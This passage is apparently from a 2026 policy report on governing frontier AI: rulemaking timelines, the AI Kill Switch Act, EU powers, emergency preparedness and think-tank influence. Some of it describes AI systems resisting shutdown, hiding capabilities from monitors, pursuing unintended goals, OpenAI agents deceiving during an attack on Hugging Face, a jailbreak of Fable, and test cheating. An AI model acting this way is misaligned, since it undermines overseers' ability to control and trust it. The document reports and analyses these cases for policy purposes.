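The institute also found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks. The table applies the formula to that gap and to several government timetables.

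| Period | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Review under the June executive order | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Deadline for the first rules under the AI Kill Switch Act | 90 days | 1.5 times |
| Shortest open-weight gap | 4 months | 1.8 times |
| Typical deadline for writing new rules | 180 days | 2.4 times |
| Longest open-weight gap | 7 months | 2.8 times |

If officials began a 180-day rulemaking when models could complete one-hour tasks, models could complete tasks of nearly two and a half hours by the end. A threshold based on the earlier tests might then be out of date, although completing tasks 2.4 times as long does not make models 2.4 times as dangerous. Later models improved faster than the February trend. If the doubling time were three months, task length would grow to about 3.9 times its starting value over the 180 days.

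An open-weight equivalent could also appear before the rules were finished. At the short end of UK AISI's range, four months or about 122 days, it would arrive 58 days before a 180-day rulemaking ended. At the long end, it would arrive about a month after the rulemaking ended. In either case, a 30-day review would finish well before the equivalent arrived, which is a good reason to set up the legal power and the testing staff before a dangerous model exists.

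Delaying a release mainly gives defenders time to make repairs. Suppose a model can find a set of flaws that software makers need 60 days to fix. If the developer releases the model immediately, attackers who get past its safeguards have up to 60 days to exploit those flaws. A 30-day delay cuts that to at most 30 days if defenders use the model during the delay. If nobody outside the government sees the model during the delay, defenders are no better prepared unless officials pass on what they learn.

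A delay at one company does little to slow the others. An open-weight developer working independently would publish its equivalent on the same date with or without the delay, though one that distilled the original might have to wait for its release. A hospital that needed 200 days to update its systems could still be exposed for 78 days if an open-weight equivalent arrived after four months. Officials could protect it better by helping to speed up its updates than by adding another 30 days to the review.

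Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, takes this argument further. He told Herrera and Nolan that the government should concentrate on hardening systems, since people or models will eventually expose the flaws anyway. His argument is strong for flaws that defenders can fix quickly, but weaker for biological weapons, because defences against them take much longer to develop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

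Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. Supporters say the bill closes a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call, in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes control.

The bill covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would update these definitions every year.

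Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. They would also have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
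- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

All four exclude structured testing. The last has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover a coding agent that ignored an instruction while doing harmless work. Officials could order only a proportionate response, but the company might still have to report every such case.

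After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would verify. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not pause the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

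A company could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. $20 million is about two weeks' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but only about three and a half hours' revenue for one with $50 billion. The largest companies might therefore find it cheaper to pay the penalty for a few days than to comply and lose customers.

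The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so a test showing that a model could attack power grids would not be enough. For a "credible risk" of an incident, the bill asks officials to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or switching users to an earlier version. The emergency power would not have covered Amazon's report in June, because people had bypassed Fable's safeguards and the model had not escaped control. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to letting the government act on a warning, because its emergency orders require an imminent risk rather than a completed incident.

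Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair for the next Congress on 18 November, so he will be in a good position to try again if the bill fails.

### Europe's powers and the channel to China

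The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a clearer route to restricting a general-purpose model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a concrete risk. The Commission can demand documents, and it can evaluate the model if the documents are inadequate or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

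The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. This gives a company more opportunity to respond to the evidence than Anthropic had on 12 June, but it would be hard to complete in a day. The Commission can also only control what developers offer in the EU. When the US government suspended Fable, European customers lost access too. Some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

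American officials have no comparable power over Chinese developers. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on the technology. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese systems, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. Either government could also use it to warn the other about a stolen or newly released model, but the government receiving the warning would not have to act.

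### Preparing for an emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined whether the US government could handle three possible emergencies: a model escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It identified gaps in the government's ability to detect and respond to them. The events of June 2026 resembled the third case, except that they involved hacking instead of biological weapons.

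RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) concentrated on the first case. It called for clearer definitions and for procedures to detect an incident, alert the right people and contain it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed weaknesses in detection. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, contained them.

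Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI and a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, described the response to Mythos and Fable as a "pickup game" in which companies and officials made up the rules as they went. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent centre where officials and developers would share classified information about threats. It would start with biological risks, for which no established channel exists. A company that discovers a biological danger may break export-control law by sharing the details, so it can be safer for the company to stay silent.

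The centre would need secure computers, staff with security clearances, and exercises in which companies and officials rehearse a crisis. Hersman wants a barrier to stop officials from using shared information to punish a company. This would encourage companies to be candid, but it would have to let officials act on the information to protect the public in an emergency. Security clearances are also slow to obtain, and many employees of AI companies are not US citizens.

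A former head of CISA wants a faster arrangement that needs no new agency or law. The opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) proposes that company experts and security officials meet every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. One senior White House official would receive their assessment and could order more tests or convene an emergency response. According to Lau and colleagues, the new House caucus on AI safety plans a smaller version that would use members' contacts to find out what caused an incident and inform the response.

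### Triggers agreed in advance

Companies and governments could also decide in advance how they would respond to particular evidence. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model reached a specified capability, its developer would delay it unless specified safeguards were in place.

After the June suspension, Anthropic proposed something similar for jailbreaks. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

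By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria, since it was narrow and other models could do the same work. It might score higher on the others, because the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The June proposal does not say how to combine the scores, so officials and the company could have used the same scale and still disagreed about Fable. They would at least have known that they disagreed about how much the jailbreak added, and comparing Fable with other models could have helped settle this.

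Fixed triggers have other weaknesses. They depend on tests, and METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol changed greatly depending on how METR treated cheating. A developer could also adjust a model to stay just below the trigger. Hersman warns that measures designed for hacking will not suit biological threats, where the path from ability to harm is less clear and much of the evidence is secret. The former CISA head wants officials to consider weak signals together and act before the evidence is complete, which they could not do under a rule based on a single score.

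These objections are strongest against automatic shutdowns. A trigger that required only a private warning to defenders or an extra week of testing could take effect the same day and would do little damage if it turned out to be wrong. Officials could meanwhile decide whether the evidence justified a suspension. A law that allowed suspensions should also specify what the developer must do to end one, because Anthropic spent much of June 2026 trying to find that out.

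## How policy research organisations put options before officials

Hersman works at a think tank, and Karnofsky was at one when he proposed agreeing on triggers in advance. Think tanks, institutes and university centres have supplied many of the other ideas, including the clearinghouse. They can have an option written up and ready when someone with the power to pass a law or sign an order has to decide.

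### Why officials look outside

Governments employ few people who understand frontier models. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official recalled that early government reviews of new models involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected the models to do. The official thought agencies could now test models on their own. Khan (2026), who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is less confident. She writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the government still lacks access to models, the newest testing methods and the developers' specialists. She wants policymakers to build the capacity to develop policy themselves, so that they do more than ratify what companies propose.

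Legislative staff have to explain subjects they don't research themselves. When California's SB 53 reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, the committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), took its three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments had commissioned that report for an international summit held months earlier, and nearly 100 experts from 30 countries had helped to write it. The analysis also quoted the report twice on the "evidence dilemma": early rules may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

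Decisions also come quickly. A draft of Trump's AI order was still circulating in the 24 hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May 2026. He signed the revised version 12 days later, and agencies then had 30 days to form a clearinghouse. That is too little time for a year-long study, so officials use existing research. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that improvising like this will work less well for future AI risks.

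### How a proposal travels

Researchers often turn a long paper into a short memo. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published its clearinghouse design in 2024. Kraprayoon and two IAPS colleagues also wrote a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. They reduced the design to instructions for Congress, including which office should run the clearinghouse, so a congressional aide could use the memo without reading the paper.

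Some groups help with the bill itself. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, and SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. When the governor signed it, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the result the end of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy".

Organisations can also respond to government requests for comment. IAPS (2025) replied to a federal consultation by recommending standards for evaluating new AI capabilities and "coordinated visibility across government, industry, and research institutions". Such replies are public and therefore easy to trace, but they prove only that officials received the idea.

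The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs fellowships that place AI specialists in federal agencies and Washington think tanks. Other fellowships pay people to develop proposals. The Federation of American Scientists chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants and wants them to produce "detailed, actionable policy solutions" (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*).

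Staff also move between research and government. Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and now heads RAND, a large research organisation. According to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he brought Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it each month.

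Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The documents show how he got the job, but not that CSET told him what to do in it.

Dean Ball, whose paper proposed private bodies to certify AI developers, worked in the Trump White House. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble Ball's certifiers, but the resemblance alone does not show that the bill's sponsors used his paper.

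The effects of crisis exercises are harder to trace because participants come away with contacts and habits rather than a document. CISA and companies practised responding to an AI security incident in June 2024. Hersman wants her proposed centre to run such exercises regularly.

Finally, researchers assess other people's proposals in public. OpenAI published a plan for federal law on 2 June 2026, and by 18 June Khan had marked it up clause by clause. She found that the plan never defined "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term. The plan would require CAISI to test models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan also warned that if Congress overrode state laws before the new tests existed, there would be a period with neither. A legislator could turn each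 of these points into an amendment.

### Telling influence from resemblance

An official decision may match an earlier proposal because someone used the proposal, or because two groups facing the same problem had the same idea. How much a match should count depends on how likely it was without any influence:

odds of influence after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of the match with influence ÷ chance of the match without it)

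Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that officials used a proposal. A common word such as "clearinghouse" might appear 80 per cent of the time if they had used it and 60 per cent of the time if they had not. Finding that word raises the chance of influence only to 57 per cent. Finding an unusual phrase that would appear 40 per cent of the time with influence and 2 per cent without raises it to 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why distinctive wording is stronger evidence of influence than a shared idea. A statement by someone who took part is usually stronger evidence than either.

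### RAND and the reporting duty of 2023

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in Biden's Executive Order 14110. Section 4 of the order required reporting on large models. The letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) contains most of the public evidence of RAND's role, though Cruz was a fierce critic of the order.

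According to the letter, Matheny acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Politico reported a larger role for RAND, whose staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4.

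Cruz went further and claimed that the order took up all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The letter cites the testimony and the order but does not list the recommendations or compare the wording, so it does not show whether the reporting duty was one of them. Forty-one days after the hearing, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The White House may already have been drafting the order with RAND's help when Alstott testified, in which case his testimony and the order could match because both came from the same conversations.

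There is good evidence that RAND helped with the order, and Politico connects RAND to the section containing the reporting duty. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell which sentences RAND wrote or whether the White House would have imposed the duty anyway.

### California's expert group and SB 53

The California case has a much fuller public record. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that rules for frontier models needed a firmer basis in evidence. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

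Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January. On 9 July, three weeks after the report, he announced amendments that would expand the bill. Encode AI (2025) said the same day that the amendments would "codify" the group's recommendations. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "seeks to implement" the report, and Wiener said in a statement to the committee that he had drawn on the report.

The law also shares some of the report's wording. Wiener quoted the report's warning about "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". The findings at the start of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", in the same order. The findings also credit the working group by name. After Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, the group's leaders said in a statement released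 by the Office of the Governor of California (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

That is strong evidence that legislators used the report, but weaker evidence that the ideas began there. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the group's draft principles closely resembled the vetoed bill, which Li had lobbied against. Wiener said the draft built on conversations the legislature had begun the year before. The report may have contributed less to Wiener's ideas than to making them acceptable to Newsom.

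The legislature also changed the bill considerably after July. The table compares the July text, including amendments the committee proposed, with the law.

| Provision | July 2025 | Law signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | Not required; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
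| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
| Models covered by incident reporting | All of a large developer's general-purpose models | Only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Urgent incidents | Report within 24 hours | Kept |
| Public summary of incidents | Every year | Kept |

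According to the committee, the audit requirement came from the group's recommendation to use third-party assessments. The law kept the idea of these assessments but no longer requires audits. Earlier drafts would also have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions. The final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature instead, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

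A year later, the narrower definitions made OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face breach much less clear. Under the July text, OpenAI would not have had to judge whether its agents' deception increased the risk of catastrophe, and the training compute behind its internal model would not have mattered. The Institute for Law & AI's 2026 proposals would restore much of what the legislature removed. Several business groups opposed the July bill or wanted it amended, but these documents do not show who asked for each change.

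### The clearinghouse

Of the three cases, the clearinghouse has the weakest evidence. IAPS proposed one in 2024, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 created one in June 2026. The White House had launched it under the name Gold Eagle by 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026). In May, while the order was under discussion, IAPS had also published Rosen and Covino's memo *After Mythos*, which proposed a central hub for information about AI risks. The documents differ on nearly every point of design.

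| Document | What the office would collect | Who would run it | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues, 2024 | Reports on what models can do | A government coordinator | For some reports |
| Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024 | The same | The Commerce Department's export-control office | Yes |
| Rosen and Covino, May 2026 | Information on AI risks, including secret intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Testing agreements would be negotiated |
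| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Flaws in software | Treasury | No |
| Moran's reporting bill, June 2026 | Dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Commerce Department | Yes |

The clearinghouse proposed by IAPS would have received reports of a model's ability to find software flaws. Treasury's clearinghouse will help to fix those flaws, but the order, as published in the Federal Register, does not require it to collect reports on the model.

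In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, written after Trump signed the order, Rosen and O'Brien said that the order "advances several recommendations" from the May memo. They did not claim that officials had used the memo, and they did not mention the two 2024 papers, although O'Brien had worked on both. No known shared draft, distinctive wording or statement by an official connects the memo or either paper to the order.

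The match has other explanations. Software companies and governments have long used coordinators to handle security flaws, and IAPS based its design on that practice. By mid-2026 several groups were proposing similar channels between government and industry, according to War on the Rocks. Mythos had also just shown why officials might need such a channel.

Moran's bill is closer to the 2024 memo, since both would require developers to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department. But the department had already collected information from developers under Biden's order, and Moran could have started from that, so the similarity doesn't establish a link between the memo and the bill either.

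In May, IAPS recommended the office of the Director of National Intelligence as a hub for information about risks. Trump chose the Director to coordinate AI policy in the autumn, but that is a different job, so the overlap may also be a coincidence.

### How organisations narrow the choice

Organisations also influence officials by grading policy options. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and found only partial or vague agreement. Someone who thought SB 53 should deal only with catastrophic risk might leave out data stewardship and score it higher.

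The Cato Institute sorted Senator Cantwell's October framework into "the Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain", and counted NIST's preference for voluntary guidance in the framework's favour, though a supporter of binding rules could count it as a fault. A post on MIRI's governance blog described the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as a welcome first step, which encouraged support for the bill while keeping a stricter law as the goal.

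Wording can make an option easier or harder to defend. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Encode AI, which supports rules for frontier developers, described the reaction in technology policy circles as "a minor panic". Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that David Sacks dismissed the May draft of the order as "just something doomers wanted", although it already ruled out compulsory licensing.

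After Trump signed the order, Sacks said its voluntary scheme should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not to minor updates (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026). The order itself leaves the NSA to set that threshold. UK AISI's experience with Mythos Preview is a reason for caution about excluding updates, because a later version under the same name did noticeably better.

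The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the same voluntary scheme "de facto" licensing, and Conner used the phrase in a title in October. Legislators who accept that description would have to decide how to make an existing licensing system fair, while those who accept the order's own description would see a law with the power to block releases as a large new step.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed about what Trump had turned down. In FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Warner said he had seen an earlier draft that was "stronger than strictly voluntary". Bessent replied that only a deadline had changed. The administration had not published its drafts, so other legislators could not easily check whether officials had considered and rejected a compulsory version.

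An organisation can also leave an option off its list, and an official who reads only that list may not consider it. The ten recommendations in IAPS's May memo include stronger security, more testing and a reserve of experts, but no government power to block a release. Leadership Now's November roadmap included that power, along with compulsory incident reports and liability rules, according to Lau and colleagues.

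A paper narrows officials' choices most when it declares an option impossible. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, states that neither developers nor the government can limit the spread of open-weight models. That is true once people have downloaded the weights, but the statement leaves out the possibility that a government could try to stop an American company from publishing them.

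The same organisation says open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average. UK AISI estimated four to seven months for hacking, and IAPS estimated in its memo that China's AI industry was seven to eight months behind. These figures measure different things, but an official who saw only the first might conclude that a 180-day rulemaking would always end too late.

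## How much influence policy research has, and whose interests it serves

A think tank can shape the options officials consider without affecting which one they choose. Measuring its influence requires knowing what officials would have done without it, and the RAND and California cases show that outsiders can rarely know this.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Several groups often want the same policy. In December 2025, S&P Global reported that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all supported a moratorium on state AI rules. The next month, a coalition asked Congress for a temporary moratorium in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). If Congress passed one, each of these supporters could claim credit for it.

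Officials also look for research that supports a choice they have already made, a practice specialists call tactical use. Federal agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and they often cite them. But in Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text (described in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

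Organisations also publicise their successes more than their failures. If officials adopt two of a group's 20 recommendations, the group will probably announce those two. Someone who reads only its announcements would not learn that officials ignored the other 18, or that they might have adopted the two anyway.

### Experiments with lawmakers and mayors

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random which officials receive research. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 trial that did this with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Some offices explained what they needed to know about child and family policy and then met researchers with the right expertise. The others received publicly available material.

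Over the next six months, about 23 per cent more of the offices in the first group introduced bills containing research language. Their staff also rated research 7 per cent more valuable for understanding issues, but not significantly more valuable for making specific decisions or defending existing positions.

A bill could count as containing research language if it only called for a new study, so the trial does not show that research changed what the bills would do. It does suggest that congressional staff will use experts who offer relevant knowledge, and this probably applies to AI, a subject in which few staff specialize. But Crowley and colleagues allowed no lobbying, while many AI policy groups want a particular law passed. Family policy also has decades of studies behind it, whereas nobody has compared countries with and without a power to block AI models, so staff have less evidence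 for checking an AI expert's advice.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether learning about research led officials to adopt a policy. At a convention in Brazil, the researchers randomly invited some of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute talk on studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. When they checked 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were using reminders. Attending the talk raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points.

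Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was smaller:

0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 percentage points

An organisation that invited 100 mayors would therefore change policy in about four municipalities.

In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most changed their beliefs when they learned a study's results, but about a quarter did not. The officials gave larger studies more weight, though probably not enough. The researchers estimated that one study deserved about 11 times the weight of a smaller one, but officials gave it less than twice as much. Officials who read that an AI model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts could similarly trust such a small sample too much.

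Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial, and because a mayor can approve them alone. Persuading an agency to use a standard form for AI test results might be comparable. Creating a power to block AI releases would require a majority in Congress and would face well-funded opposition, so the 10-point effect is weak evidence of how far research could advance that proposal. The researchers also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

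### Which research each party cites

Even officials who use research may see only part of it. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 left- and right-leaning think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

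Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. Many papers were cited only once, so they could not have appeared in both. Allowing for this, the researchers calculated that the overlap would be 12 to 13 per cent if party made no difference, about twice what they found. In one pair of think-tank papers on the minimum wage, the left-leaning authors mostly cited work on who gains from an increase, and the right-leaning authors cited work on lost jobs. Only one of the 62 studies they cited between them appeared in both papers.

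The later study *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) focuses on papers cited by both parties. These made up 6.7 per cent of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science*.

These figures may overstate the division over frontier AI. The data end in 2021, before the current debate, and Furnas and colleagues left out centrist think tanks. Several of the main AI bills also have sponsors from both parties. But AI policy has a close equivalent to the minimum-wage example. One group can cite studies of catastrophic risk, another can cite studies of compliance costs, and a legislator who reads either group's argument will find it well supported.

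### Studies of influence on AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets policies that benefit it at the public's expense (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024). The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and foundations, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

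In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a main channel of influence. Companies set the agenda by persuading officials which problems matter, for example by arguing that regulation could mean losing a race with China. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as private meetings, and ten mentioned influence through universities, which depend on companies for money and computing power. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than officials do.

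Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep out competitors, and the use of regulation against rivals came up in only three interviews. The interviewers gave the experts a list of possible channels of industry influence, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before California and the European Union had frontier rules in force and before AI companies earned tens of billions of dollars a year.

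Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. They searched news articles published around large international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Wei and colleagues would not call something capture without evidence that a law would otherwise have been different. News coverage seldom provides that evidence, though it can show that companies promoted a message or hired former officials.

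Tran and colleagues tested the narrower claim that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses. Commenters of every type cited their own organisation's work, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations.

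This is evidence against the claim, at least for public comments. In tests, the software that collected the citations missed between a tenth and a fifth of them, which is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether agencies followed the comments, and companies have other ways to reach officials. Industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count by Cheng and Tanglis that Wei and colleagues cite.

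### The dispute over money

Much of the research on catastrophic risk from AI depends on philanthropy. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $55 million in 2019 to start CSET, the Georgetown centre. Politico reported that it gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, the year RAND helped with President Biden's order.

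Critics say these grants gave one set of donors too much influence over federal policy. Benjamin Buchanan, who moved from CSET to the White House, has said he answered only to the president and senior staff. Critics also say that talk of catastrophe helps large developers by justifying rules that small ones cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its strictest requirements.

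Companies spend money on policy too. Wei and colleagues found that companies pay for some technical posts in government, which gives officials expertise they lack but may make them less likely to favour strict rules. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised to fund candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its leaders say they want one national framework instead of conflicting state laws.

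On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The company said effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Both companies' money supports policies that their leaders defend in public, and both have a commercial stake in the result.

Donors can influence a debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers favour a power to block releases and 20 oppose all new rules. A donor who pays ten of the first group to work full-time in Washington will make their view seem more common than it is, even if they write only what they already believed. A company that pays ten of the second group will make opposition to new rules seem more common. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry often exerts influence by supporting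 people who already agree with it. Who paid for a paper can explain why it exists, but readers still have to check whether its argument is right.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The trade group CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. It published its estimate on 28 November 2025, while Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) includes the calculation, so anyone can check it.

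Of the $600 billion, $561 billion is extra tax revenue. The calculation starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. CCIA multiplies this by the official projection of GDP for that year and by the share that the government usually collects in revenue:

$43.9 trillion × 1.5% × 17.3% ≈ $114 billion

It then adds smaller amounts for the years from 2026, as the effect of AI builds up.

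Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, but CCIA treats all of it as the effect of preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP while states kept their laws. Penn Wharton published the forecast in September 2025, two months after the Senate had rejected a moratorium on those laws. A better calculation would be:

extra revenue from preemption = f × $561 billion

Here f is the share of AI's effect on GDP that would not happen without preemption. Nobody has measured it, and the result depends almost entirely on it:

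| Value of f | Extra federal revenue, 2026 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent, as CCIA assumes | $561 billion |
| 20 per cent | $112 billion |
| 5 per cent | $28 billion |
| 0 | Nothing |

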